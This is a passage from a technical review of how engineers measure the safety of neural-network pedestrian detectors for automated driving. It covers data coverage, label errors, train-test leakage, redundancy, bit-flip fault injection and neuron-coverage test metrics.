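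Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a system that checks the ODD on board a car but sufficient for offline audits with human oversight. Labels for things that aren't there are a bigger problem for coverage than missing labels, because they make empty cells look full and nobody looks for the missing scenes. A missing label can make a filled cell look empty, but at worst the team then collects an unnecessary image.

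The main experiment can't show how often this happens, because each image has only one reference label. On Mapillary Vistas, a street-image data set with coarser categories, 82% of GPT-4o's labels were correct. If errors were independent, both labels of a pair would be correct in 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of cases. About a third of the cells that appear to hold exactly one image would then be empty. People should therefore check the sparsely filled cells, which takes far less time than labelling every image.

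### Balance and representativeness

A data set can have full coverage even if almost all of its images show sunny days. Balance describes how evenly the images are spread over the cells, and engineers can check it by counting the images in each cell. Sahu and Carlan suggest this check to address cells with a single image. A team can then collect more images of rare conditions or give them more weight in training.

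Representativeness is how closely the data match the traffic that the car will meet. One simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share of the data and its share of the traffic. Suppose that a car will spend 60% of its time in daylight, 15% at dusk and 25% at night, but that its images are 90% daylight, 5% dusk and 5% night. The distance is (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30, so 30% of the images would have to change from daylight to dusk or night for the shares to match.

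The true shares can only be estimated. Abrecht and colleagues point out that developers only see samples of the real distribution, and that how they sample can introduce systematic differences. If a fleet records mostly during office hours, its records will understate the share of night driving, and a data set that matches those records will wrongly look representative.

A data set generally can't be both balanced and representative, since real traffic is unbalanced. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) compares test sets that cover all pairs, triples or quadruples of properties. These test sets were spread almost evenly over the listed properties, and they resembled the training data less as the coverage requirement became stricter. An average miss rate on such a set is therefore not an estimate of the miss rate in traffic.

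Engineers can correct for this if they know the real shares. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night, its miss rate is 3% on a test set with equal numbers of day and night pedestrians. If a fifth of the pedestrians in real traffic appear at night, the expected rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. The balanced set is still useful because it has enough night images to measure the night miss rate with some precision.

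### Label errors

Both training and scoring treat the labels as correct, so engineers need to know how often the labels are wrong. The most direct method is to have careful annotators label a sample again, match their boxes with the original ones, and count the disagreements. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) distinguishes missing boxes, misaligned boxes and boxes with the wrong class. The counts depend on the matching rules and the minimum object size, so an error rate means little without these settings. For example, with a stricter IoU threshold, a badly placed box no longer matches the object, and the error counts as a missing box instead of a misaligned one.

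*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compares the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, with new, high-quality labels and finds that at least 18% of the original labels were missing or inaccurate. *AutoVDC* (2025), which uses vision-language models to look for errors, reports only 39 genuine errors in a KITTI test set. But the kinds of error it describes all involve existing boxes, such as a van labelled as a car or a box around a completely hidden object, and a search through existing boxes can't find a pedestrian whom nobody labelled.

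Missing labels can make a detector's miss rate look far lower than it is, because people who are hard for annotators to see are often hard for the detector too. Suppose that 1,000 pedestrians appear in the test images and the annotators overlooked 100 of them. The detector misses 50 pedestrians, 40 of whom have no label. The measured miss rate is then 10 out of 900 labelled pedestrians, or 1.1%, although the true rate is 5%. The 60 unlabelled pedestrians that the detector found count as false alarms. Before retraining a detector to remove its false alarms, a team should check the images to confirm that the alarms are false.

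Tools for finding label errors are fairly new. For *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), Song, Borg and colleagues worked with the camera maker Axis Communications to find research that could help the company test its data sets. They searched 180 studies, nearly all from before 2020, and selected the five most relevant. None offered a way to find mislabelled images or to assess bias between training and test data.

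Automatic search can't yet replace careful relabelling. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports that its method missed up to 66% of the label errors. It adds that correcting a data set with poor-quality annotations may introduce more errors than it removes. A team that wants to show a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would do best to have several people label the test set independently, even if it can't afford this for the much larger training set.

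### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when test images contain information that the network has already seen in training. Engineers can detect it by computing a perceptual hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes little when the image is slightly altered, and counting the test images whose hashes nearly match those of training images. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this method for object detection data.

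*Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) shows how duplicates shared between training and test data affect the measured performance of a network that outlines buildings in overhead images. The network's average precision was 79.7 on test images that also appeared in the training set and 65.4 on new images. It was 79.4 on the whole test set, so duplicates probably made up most of that set. The overall result therefore overstated the network's performance on new images by 14 points.

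Engineers need the position of each recording to find streets that appear in both sets on different days, because comparing fingerprints won't reveal them. They can then calculate the share of test images taken within, say, 100 metres of a training image, or compare the results with those on a split that puts each place in only one set. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving data sets that include the same places in their training and test data. Networks that draw road maps from camera images performed significantly worse when the researchers separated the locations.

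*Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) found direct signs of memorisation in networks that steer a car from sensor data and also predict a map of the road. Some correctly mapped an intersection that no camera could see. Two of these networks use only the current frame, so they must have learned the intersection in training, not from earlier frames of the same drive. Networks trained without images of that area didn't map it. In another scene, the networks that hadn't trained on the area turned too far left and off the drivable area, while the networks that had trained there passed safely.

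A pedestrian detector might learn that a person usually stands at a certain bus stop. Assigning each place entirely to either the training set or the test set keeps this from inflating the test score. Abrecht and colleagues mention Cityscapes, a set of street images in which each city belongs to only one split. They also recommend keeping back a final test set that the developers never see, because developers can learn something about the images even from repeated scores.

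### Domain gaps and synthetic images

A domain gap is a loss of performance when images come from a different source than the training data, such as another camera or country. To measure it, engineers train a detector on one data set and test it on another. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested leading pedestrian detectors this way and found that they performed well on the data set they were trained on but poorly on others. A general-purpose detector did much better on unfamiliar data. Hasan and colleagues suspect that the specialised designs were too closely tailored to the popular benchmarks.

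*Pedestrian Detection* (2022) notes that detectors generalise poorly even between ECP and CityPersons, two data sets with similar camera positions, image resolutions and locations. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a detector will work well with a new camera just because the images look the same to an engineer.

A detector can score lower on the second data set because its images are harder, even without a domain gap. Ünal and colleagues measured GPT-4o's recall at 0.92 on Mapillary Vistas and 0.72 on their own images, although they trained it on neither. They attribute the difference mainly to their finer and rarer categories. Separating the two effects requires a second detector of the same design, trained on the new source. If the original detector misses 8% of pedestrians at home and 20% abroad, while one trained abroad misses 12% there, then harder images account for 4 of the 12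 additional percentage points and the domain gap accounts for the other 8.

Synthetic images, whether from a simulator or made by adding snow or fog to real photographs, are useful for filling empty cells, but they introduce their own domain gap. The Fréchet distance, a common measure of realism, compares the feature values that a network computes for real and synthetic images. For a single feature, it is the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If a feature averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0 in real images, and 2.5 with 0.8 in synthetic ones, the result is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. A distance of zero means that the two sets match in these statistics, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector makes the same mistakes on both.

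Comparing the detector's mistakes directly is more informative. If the team has even a few hundred real images of snow, it can add artificial snow to comparable dry scenes and measure the miss rate on each set. If the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in real snow and 30% in artificial snow, much of its difficulty with the artificial images comes from the way the software draws snowflakes. If the rates are reversed, the artificial images understate how often the detector misses pedestrians in real snow. The weather effects in the next two case studies were not checked this way.

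### A procedure for collecting a test set

Each of these metrics exposes a different defect, so Sahu and Carlan combine several in one procedure. A team needs an initial test set, a selection of metrics, and safety requirements from which to derive target values. It then proceeds in four steps:

1. Choose a data metric and identify the type of defect it addresses. For pairwise coverage, that is a data set that fails to cover the ODD.
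2. Compute the metric. If it falls short of its target, collect new images until it doesn't.
3. Run the network on the new images. If it performs worse than on the old ones, the new images contain critical cases and are worth keeping.
4. If other types of defect remain, choose another metric and start again.

Sahu and Carlan tried this on two networks. For the first, which recognises stop signs, they used a German data set with 43 classes of traffic sign. The second is the network that marks railway tracks. They trained it on 4,200 images from the RailSem19 data set and tested it on 1,000. For the tracks, they report the mean IoU over the classes.

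| Network | Images added | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Artificial snow | Miss rate | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Stop signs | Noise computed to mislead the network | Other signs taken for stop signs | not given | 25.82% |
| Stop signs | Images altered to produce new neuron activation patterns | Miss rate | 3.33% | 98.33% |
| Railway tracks | Artificial fog | Mean IoU | 57.68% | 43.87% |
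| Railway tracks | Random pixel noise | Mean IoU | 57.89% | below 5% |

They also added a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data. The miss rate in snow fell to 7.9%, but only for the images the monitor accepted. The misleading noise still succeeded in about 22% of cases. A lower miss rate is of little use if the monitor rejects most snowy images, because the car then gets no result for them.

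Sahu and Carlan first measured a pairwise coverage of 712 out of 714 cells, or 99.7%, for the railway data, although the images showed only sunny, cloudy and rainy weather. The lack of fog did not lower the coverage because the people who chose the labels had not included it. When Sahu and Carlan added fog, the mean IoU fell by nearly 14 points.

The other results are weaker evidence about real traffic. Sahu and Carlan had too few resources to collect new images, so they altered existing ones, and they leave open whether synthetic test data can replace real data. Step 3 also favours any image that the network gets wrong, even one that no camera would produce. A miss rate of 98.33% suggests that many of the altered signs may no longer have looked like anything on a real road. Sahu and Carlan say that engineers should check whether artificial disturbances can occur within the ODD. That check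 belongs in step 3, before the team decides which images to keep.

The finished test set is deliberately difficult and therefore not representative, so a team can't use its miss rate to judge whether the network meets a target such as one missed pedestrian in 200,000. The team needs a separate, representative set for that.

### What full coverage can miss

The railway data illustrate the main weakness of coverage: it includes only the conditions that someone thought to list. In the example with 21 cells, adding fog as a fourth kind of weather creates five new cells, three that pair fog with a surface and two that pair it with a road shape. The coverage of a data set that filled all 21 cells drops from 100% to 21/26, or 81%, even though its images are the same.

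A longer list helps, but it makes the table much larger. If engineers recorded only whether each of the 232 elements in the study by Ünal and colleagues was present, they would have 26,796 pairs of elements and 107,184 cells. Many of these combinations would be impossible or irrelevant, and someone would have to decide which.

Pairwise coverage can also miss failures that need three conditions at once. A detector may work for dark clothing at night, rain at night and dark clothing in rain, but fail for dark clothing in rain at night. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that combinatorial testing assumes most failures involve only a few interacting conditions. Full pairwise coverage doesn't test whether this assumption holds for the network.

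One response is to cover triples instead of pairs. The 20 conditions in the first example form 1,140 triples with 27 combinations each, or 30,780 cells. (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka give 10,260, which is a third of the correct number.) In a simulator, engineers can set all 20 conditions, so a moderate number of images can fill these cells. On real roads, they have to wait for the right weather, traffic and light to coincide. A reasonable compromise is to require triples only for conditions that plausibly reinforce one another, such as darkness, rain and clothing, and pairs for the rest.

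Even a complete table of conditions omits details that are present in the pixels the network receives. Two images labelled "rainy, tarmac, curvy" may differ in glare, clothing, background and distance. Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in varied situations on real roads, because the images then also contain random details that nobody specified. A test track or simulator provides far fewer such details.

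Teams can search systematically for conditions that are missing from the list. Sahu and Carlan describe CV-HAZOP, a method that combines properties of a scene with guide words. For example, combining "light source intensity" with "more" leads engineers to consider overexposed objects. They can do this before recording any images, but it still relies on their imagination.

Another approach starts from the recordings. Song and colleagues describe software that predicts the next frame of a video from earlier ones and flags objects it fails to predict. It found unusual situations in Cityscapes without a list of what to look for. Other methods use a network's activations to measure how unfamiliar an image is. Axis tried one of these, but the calculation didn't scale to its data sets, which contain between 100,000 and 10 million images.

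Some conditions don't exist yet when the team collects its data. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, and expect that a detector trained before scooters appeared would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in operation and identify new risks as the surroundings change. Engineers then have to add the new condition to their list, recalculate coverage and collect images for the empty cells.

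## Measuring speed, redundancy and fault tolerance of the architecture

Good training data does not help if the detector's boxes arrive too late, or if a fault in the car's computer corrupts them. Engineers can check a design for some of these problems before training, but others require a trained network:

| Measurement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Operations, number of weights, memory for the weights | The layout of the network |
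| Computing time | A network running on the car's own computer; untrained weights give a first estimate |
| How often two detectors miss the same pedestrian | Both trained detectors and labelled images |
| Sensitivity to flipped bits | A trained network and test images |

These metrics show whether a design can meet its deadlines and survive faults, but not what the network has learned. A detector with random weights has the same operation count and memory use as a trained one, so it could meet every efficiency target without recognising any pedestrians. Similarly, a fault-tolerant network may miss every wheelchair user both before and after a bit flips.

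### Operations, memory and computing time

Engineers can calculate operations and memory by hand. For example, a layer might apply 64 filters at 480 × 270 positions, with each filter covering 3 × 3 positions in 64 channels. The layer has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, which take up about 147 kilobytes at 32 bits each. It uses every weight at every position, so one image takes 4.8 billion multiplications. Halving the width and height of the image cuts this to 1.2 billion and leaves the number of weights unchanged. But it also halves the height in pixels of a distant pedestrian, whom the network may then fail to detect.

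Operation counts are only a rough guide to computing time, since a processor can spend much of its time moving data. A timing test on the car's computer has to include the car's other software, which competes for the same processor. Sämann and colleagues distinguish the efficiency of the network alone from its efficiency together with its safety mechanisms, such as monitors that run alongside it. The network and these mechanisms together have to meet the deadline.

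An average processing time can hide late results. If a detector normally takes 40 ms per frame but takes 140 ms for one frame in 1,000, its average is 40.1 ms. At 30 frames per second, it is late about every 33 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in the extra 100 ms before it starts braking. If it would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian, braking at 6 m/s², it now hits the pedestrian at √(2 × 6 × 1.4) = 4.1 m/s, or about 15 km/h.

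Many detectors produce overlapping candidate boxes and then remove the duplicates, and this removal takes longer when the scene is crowded. A timing test therefore needs crowded scenes and trained weights. Even then, the longest observed time is only a lower bound on the worst case. A guaranteed upper bound requires analyzing the program and the processor, which is difficult when several functions share one graphics processor (GPU).

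Engineers can also test how much delay the whole car tolerates. *FaultGene* (2026) describes hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real computing hardware drives through a simulated environment. The test system delays the sensor data and treats a frame as dropped once the delay exceeds what the perception model can handle. A team could increase the delay step by step until the car no longer brakes in time, then use the result to work out the detector's deadline.

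### How compression can hide lost detections

A team whose detector is too slow can compress it. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, which cuts the memory they need to a quarter. Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant. A team can also train a small network to imitate a large one.

Each method can reduce performance more on rare cases than on common ones. Quantisation slightly changes the confidence values, so a pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.61 may fall below a threshold of 0.6. Pedestrians this close to the threshold are often small, dark or unusually dressed.

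A common importance score for pruning multiplies a weight by its gradient and squares the result. Suppose one weight scores 1 on images of wheelchair users, which make up 2% of the data, and 0 on all others, for an average of 0.02. If another weight scores 0.05 on every image, pruning removes the first weight before the second, although the first matters far more for wheelchair users.

Sämann and colleagues explain that in imitation, the small network learns from the large network's predictions, so it needs no ground-truth labels. But if the large network misses a pedestrian, the small one learns to treat that pedestrian as background.

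Suppose that, in the earlier test set of 980 people on foot and 20 wheelchair users, the detector misses 20 people on foot and 2 wheelchair users before compression. After compression, it misses 18 people on foot and 8 wheelchair users. The overall miss rate rises only from 2.2% to 2.6%, but the rate for wheelchair users rises from 10% to 40%. Engineers can find such losses by running both versions on the same images and looking at every pedestrian that only the original detects. They should repeat the comparison on disturbed images, because a compressed network may match the original in clear weather but do worse in rain.

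### Do redundant detectors fail together?

A faster detector leaves computing time for a second one. Sämann and colleagues suggest, for example, that a slower and more robust network could serve as a reference for a fast one. How much the second detector helps depends on whether it misses the same pedestrians as the first. If each detector misses a share p of all pedestrians and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

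p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they always coincide. If two detectors each miss 1% independently, they jointly miss 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.3, they jointly miss 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.31%. The second detector then reduces misses by a factor of about 3 instead of 100.

These figures assume that the car brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian, so it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If the car brakes only when both report one, it has fewer false alarms but misses 1% + 1% − 0.31% = 1.69% of pedestrians, compared with 1% for a single detector.

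*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured such correlations on small image classifiers. The researchers trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or the objects in small colour photographs, and varied the training images, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights. They repeated each experiment ten times. In another experiment, five networks each received views of three-dimensional digit models from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. The last column below applies their correlations to two hypothetical detectors that each miss 1%.

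| Networks | Correlation of errors | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (theoretical) | 0 | 0.01% |
| Digits, different viewing angles | about 0.25 | 0.26% |
| Letters, separate training images | about 0.58 | 0.58% |
| Photographs, separate training images | about 0.65 | 0.65% |
| Letters, same training images | about 0.71 | 0.71% |
| Photographs, same training images | about 0.74 | 0.74% |

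Separate training images lowered the correlation, while a different architecture or initialisation made almost no difference. This suggests that training two network designs on the same data does little to reduce the correlation. The low value for different viewing angles is encouraging, but that experiment also used a different data set, on which the individual networks made many more errors, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the angles. Gottschalk and colleagues add that their findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ more physically.

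They also tried to train the networks to differ, by penalising one for repeating the other's wrong answers. A strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy on letters fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, lowering the correlation to around 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the combined networks from about 93.5% by almost one percentage point.

Disagreement between networks, which teams sometimes use as a sign of uncertainty, gives little warning of confident errors. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images by confidence, the correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 where the networks were most confident and between 0.23 and 0.45 where they were least confident, so the networks mostly shared their confident errors.

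Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. Engineers could show that a pair misses at most one pedestrian in a million by showing that each detector misses at most one in 1,000. With the 5% error probability split equally between the two tests, this takes about 3,700 pedestrians per detector, instead of 3 million for the pair. But Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the pair directly, which removes most of the saving.

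A smaller test can still reveal a high correlation. If each detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, the two would share about one miss by chance. If they share 31, the correlation is about 0.3, and engineers can examine those cases for a common cause.

Different sensors can also share faults that don't come from the neural networks. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that redundancy works fairly well for isolated problems, such as low sun that blinds the camera but not the radar. It works less well when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, or when the calibration between sensors is wrong. For example, if a camera points one degree too far to the right, the car places a pedestrian 50 metres away about 0.9 metres to the side of their true position. The camera still seems to work normally, so checking each sensor separately won't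 reveal the fault.

### Flipped bits and faulty processors

Radiation or electrical noise can flip a bit in the car's computer. The damage depends on which bit flips and on the value it belongs to. A 32-bit number typically has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its digits. If the last digit bit of a weight of 0.5 flips, the weight changes by 0.00000006. If its highest exponent bit flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The same flip in a weight of 2.0 produces 0. *TreeFI* (2026) therefore argues that tests should account for the value that a flip corrupts, and groups values whose flips have similar effects. For the same reason, a fault test needs the trained weights.

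In a fault-injection test, engineers deliberately corrupt a value and compare the result with a fault-free run. A network with 60 million 32-bit weights has 1.9 billion weight bits, too many to test individually, so engineers test a sample. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into three object detectors (YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN). They measured the share of images in which a flip changed the number of misses or false alarms without producing an infinite or invalid value that software could detect. This share ranged from 0.4% to 1.8% for flips in neuron outputs and from 1.5% to 4.2% for flips in weights.

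Average precision was a misleading measure of the same faults. For YOLOv3 on the KITTI driving images, it fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, although no experiment corrupted more than 4.2% of the images. It fell because the faults produced many false boxes with very high confidence. In the six-box example from the first section, adding six false boxes with a confidence of 0.99 lowers average precision from 0.71 to 0.21, even if all six are in one image. With a confidence of 0.1, the same boxes would leave it at 0.71.

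For Faster R-CNN, by contrast, average precision understated the effect of faults. On KITTI, flips in neuron outputs changed it by less than 0.1%, but 0.7% of images lost an average of about a third of their correct detections.

A false object in one frame may do little harm, because tracking software can discard it. Qutub and colleagues therefore also simulated permanent faults, in which a bit is stuck at 1, on a sequence of 126 video frames. They counted a false object as persistent if it appeared in at least 10 of 15 frames, or about half a second. About 1.8% of the faults in neuron outputs and 3% of those in weights produced persistent false objects. The persistent false objects from weight faults covered more than 83% of the image on average.

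These percentages apply once a fault has occurred, so engineers have to multiply them by the fault rate to get the rate of corrupted outputs. If one uncorrected bit flip occurs every 10,000 hours and 3% of flips corrupt the output, the car has one corrupting flip in about 333,000 hours. A flipped weight can keep corrupting the output until the computer reloads the network, so a single event may last for many frames.

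Single-bit flips are also an unrealistic model of many faults. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed GPUs to neutron beams while they ran detectors and classifiers, for the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of operation on the ground. Up to 61% of the errors changed what the network detected or how it classified an image. Error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, could cut the total error rate tenfold, but it didn't stop critical errors that began in unprotected parts of the processor. For YOLOv3, the beam results were close to those of simulations that corrupted whole groups of values. The misdetection rate was 8.66 times as high as with single-bit flips alone.

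*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang et al., 2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. About half of the corrupted values became zero and only about 1% became infinite or invalid, so a check for infinite or invalid values would miss almost all of the corruption. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors affected only one bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. Tests that flip single bits uniformly at random may therefore overestimate the share of enormous values and underestimate how many values one fault corrupts. The chip in a car may behave differently, so a carmaker needs a fault model for its own processor.

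### Large pretrained and end-to-end networks

Engineers can apply the same measurements to much larger networks. A model with a billion weights needs 2 gigabytes of memory to store them at 16 bits each. Redundancy is harder to achieve, because two detectors built from the same pretrained model share its training images. The results from Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that the detectors' errors would be strongly correlated.

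*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) tested weight faults in the vision transformers ViT, DeiT and Swin. Swin's accuracy fell most abruptly as the share of flipped bits grew. With a protection method, the networks remained reliable up to about one flipped bit in 100,000, or 32,000 flips in a network with 100 million 32-bit weights. But the tests excluded the highest exponent bit, to avoid persistent infinite or invalid values. Qutub and colleagues found that flips of this bit caused nearly all the serious weight faults in their detectors, so the transformer results would probably have been worse if the tests had included it.

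An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data directly into a planned path. If it doesn't output a list of detected objects, engineers can't calculate a miss rate for pedestrians, but they can still measure how the car drives. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Openpilot's network also outputs lane lines and the state of the vehicle ahead, so the study only partly tests driving without intermediate results.

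Zhao and colleagues flipped two weight bits per run in simulated one-minute drives behind another car. They started with the 100 weights that scored highest on an importance measure used for pruning, selected the bits that changed the predicted path most, and flipped them when the car was already in a risky position.

| Flipped bits | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
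|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights, risky moment | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected bits, random moment | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected bits, risky moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Choosing when to introduce the fault also shortened the average time between the fault and the first hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. A newer openpilot version with 16-bit weights was vulnerable too, with unsafe following distances in 35% of runs and lane departures in 50%.

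These rates describe the worst faults the search could find, so they are more relevant to deliberate attacks than to radiation. But the comparison with random weights probably understates the danger of natural faults, because it included only sign-bit flips, whereas most of the selected flips were in exponent and sign bits. Error-correcting memory can also detect, but not repair, two flipped bits in the same stored word, and a car could respond by reloading the network's weights.

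Engineers can't determine from driving measurements whether the network overlooked a pedestrian or planned badly around one. To narrow down the cause, they can run the same simulated scene with and without the pedestrian. If the car should have braked but the planned path and speed are the same in both runs, the pedestrian had no effect on the plan.

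## Measuring how fully tests exercise the trained network

Any test, whether on images or on the road, exercises only part of what a network has learned. Software engineers have the same problem with ordinary programs and measure it with code coverage, the share of lines that run at least once during testing, because no test can expose an error in a line that never runs. Researchers have applied this idea to neurons but still disagree about whether it works.

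### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage is a poor measure of how fully tests exercise a neural network. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input usually ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

A network that sorts images into faces and cars illustrates neuron coverage. Some of its neurons respond to noses and others to the colour red. If the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, the error stays hidden until a test image activates both kinds of neuron, which random test images rarely do. Neuron coverage can still miss this error, because an ordinary face and a red car tested separately can together give the same coverage as the red-nosed face without triggering it.

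Pei and colleagues built a tool that alters images to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the image. In one case, a network steered correctly in a bend but steered into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. On average, the altered images gave 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones. But the tool was designed to increase both disagreement and coverage, so its results don't show how much coverage helped to find errors.

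Measured neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) scaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. For the image classifier ResNet56, the same images covered 95% of neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.3% at 0.75.

*DeepGauge* (2018) replaces the single threshold with the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data. For example, a neuron's outputs might range from 0 to 10 in training, and four test images might produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12.

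- *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides the training range into k equal sections and counts those that the test images reach. With k = 5, they reach two of five, for a value of 0.4.
- *Neuron boundary coverage* counts the two regions outside the training range. The output of 12 reaches one of them, for a value of 0.5.
- *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the region above the range, so its value for this neuron is 1.

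Engineers then average these values over all neurons. An image that no camera would produce can easily push neurons outside their training range, so high boundary coverage may reflect unrealistic images as well as rare ones.

### Combinations of active neurons

Cheng and colleagues object that the activation of a single neuron usually has no strong connection to the result of the whole network. Their neuron k-activation metric counts combinations of neurons in one layer, preferably one near the output, where neurons respond to complex features. For every group of k neurons, engineers record which on-off patterns the test images have produced:

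k-activation coverage = filled cells / (number of groups × 2<sup>k</sup>)

Four neurons form six pairs, and each pair has four possible patterns, which makes 24 cells. One image fills one cell per pair, or 6 of 24, for a coverage of 0.25. A second image that changes the state of only one neuron fills three more cells, while one that changes all four fills six more.

A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs with four cells each, or 130,560 cells in total. Triples of neurons give about 22 million cells. The first image always fills a quarter of the cells for pairs, so pair coverage is already 0.25 after one image.

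Full coverage doesn't imply a large test set, because a few images can be enough. For four neurons, five patterns are sufficient: one with all neurons off, and four with exactly one neuron off. For 256 neurons, 12 suitable patterns would fill all 130,560 cells, by a standard result in combinatorics. Real images are unlikely to produce such convenient patterns.

Unlike coverage of operating conditions, k-activation doesn't depend on a list that someone has written, so in principle it can reveal gaps that nobody thought of. However, an untested combination of activations is hard to translate into a scene to test. A team can go out and photograph rain at night, but it can't easily search for a scene that turns neuron 17 on and neuron 203 off. Some combinations may also be impossible, and engineers generally don't know which.

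The neuron activation pattern metric from the first section instead measures the share of a scenario's images that activate an unusual number of neurons. With 256 neurons and eight equal groups, each group covers a range of 32 in the number of active neurons. If most images activate between 96 and 128 neurons, the neighbouring groups also count as normal, and only images that activate fewer than 64 or more than 160 neurons are outliers.

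The metric's value depends on the number of groups. With only three groups, of which the middle one is the largest, no image can be an outlier, so the value is always 0. The metric also does not account for which neurons are active, so two images that each activate 100 neurons fall into the same group even if they have no active neurons in common. The activation monitors in *nn-dependability-kit* compare the on-off states of individual neurons during operation with those recorded in training.

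### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure how surprising each test input is by how far the network's activations for it lie from those for the training images. In their view, a good test input is surprising, but not too surprising. For example, an image of random noise might score very high but be useless for testing a pedestrian detector.

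*Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two ways to calculate surprise. The first estimates how densely the training activations lie around those of the new image, and a low density means high surprise. The second measures the distance between the new image's activations and those of the nearest training image. If a layer's two neurons output 5 and 1 for the new image and 2 and 5 for the nearest training image, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. For a classifier, engineers can use the nearest training image of the predicted class and divide this distance by the distance between that training image and the nearest one of another class. If the two distances are 5 and 10, the surprise is 0.5.

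To calculate surprise coverage, engineers divide a chosen range of surprise values into equal intervals and find the fraction that contain at least one test image. If the images fall into 13 of 20 intervals, coverage is 0.65.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested networks ranging from simple image classifiers to driving systems. Retraining on inputs selected by their surprise scores improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. Because adversarial examples are computed to mislead the network, this result provides little evidence about how well it would detect unusual pedestrians in ordinary traffic.

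Surprise is also harder to interpret for a detector because a street image contains many objects, and the highest surprise may come from an unusual building. To measure surprise for one pedestrian, engineers need the activations at that person's position. If the detector drew no box there, they need a label to find that position.

### The mutation score

Engineers can also evaluate a test set by checking whether it detects faults deliberately added to the network. They create altered copies of the network, called mutants, and run the test set on the original and on each mutant. If the results differ clearly, the test set has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed.

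*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepMutation, which creates mutants by altering a trained network directly, without retraining. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) used another tool, DeepCrime, which imitates common developer mistakes. They applied it to CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The standard test set killed 44 of 101 mutants, for a score of 0.44.

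A useful mutant of the pedestrian detector would be trained without any images of wheelchair users. If its miss rate on the test set is the same as the original's, the test set probably contains too few wheelchair users to reveal this defect. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different networks, so engineers should train the original several times and count a mutant as killed only if the difference in miss rate exceeds this random variation.

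The main drawback is computing time, since each mutant of this kind takes a full training run. If some alterations don't change the network's behaviour, the score can also be low even when the test set is good. The score measures only the quality of the test set, so a poor detector can still have a test set that reveals every mutant.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

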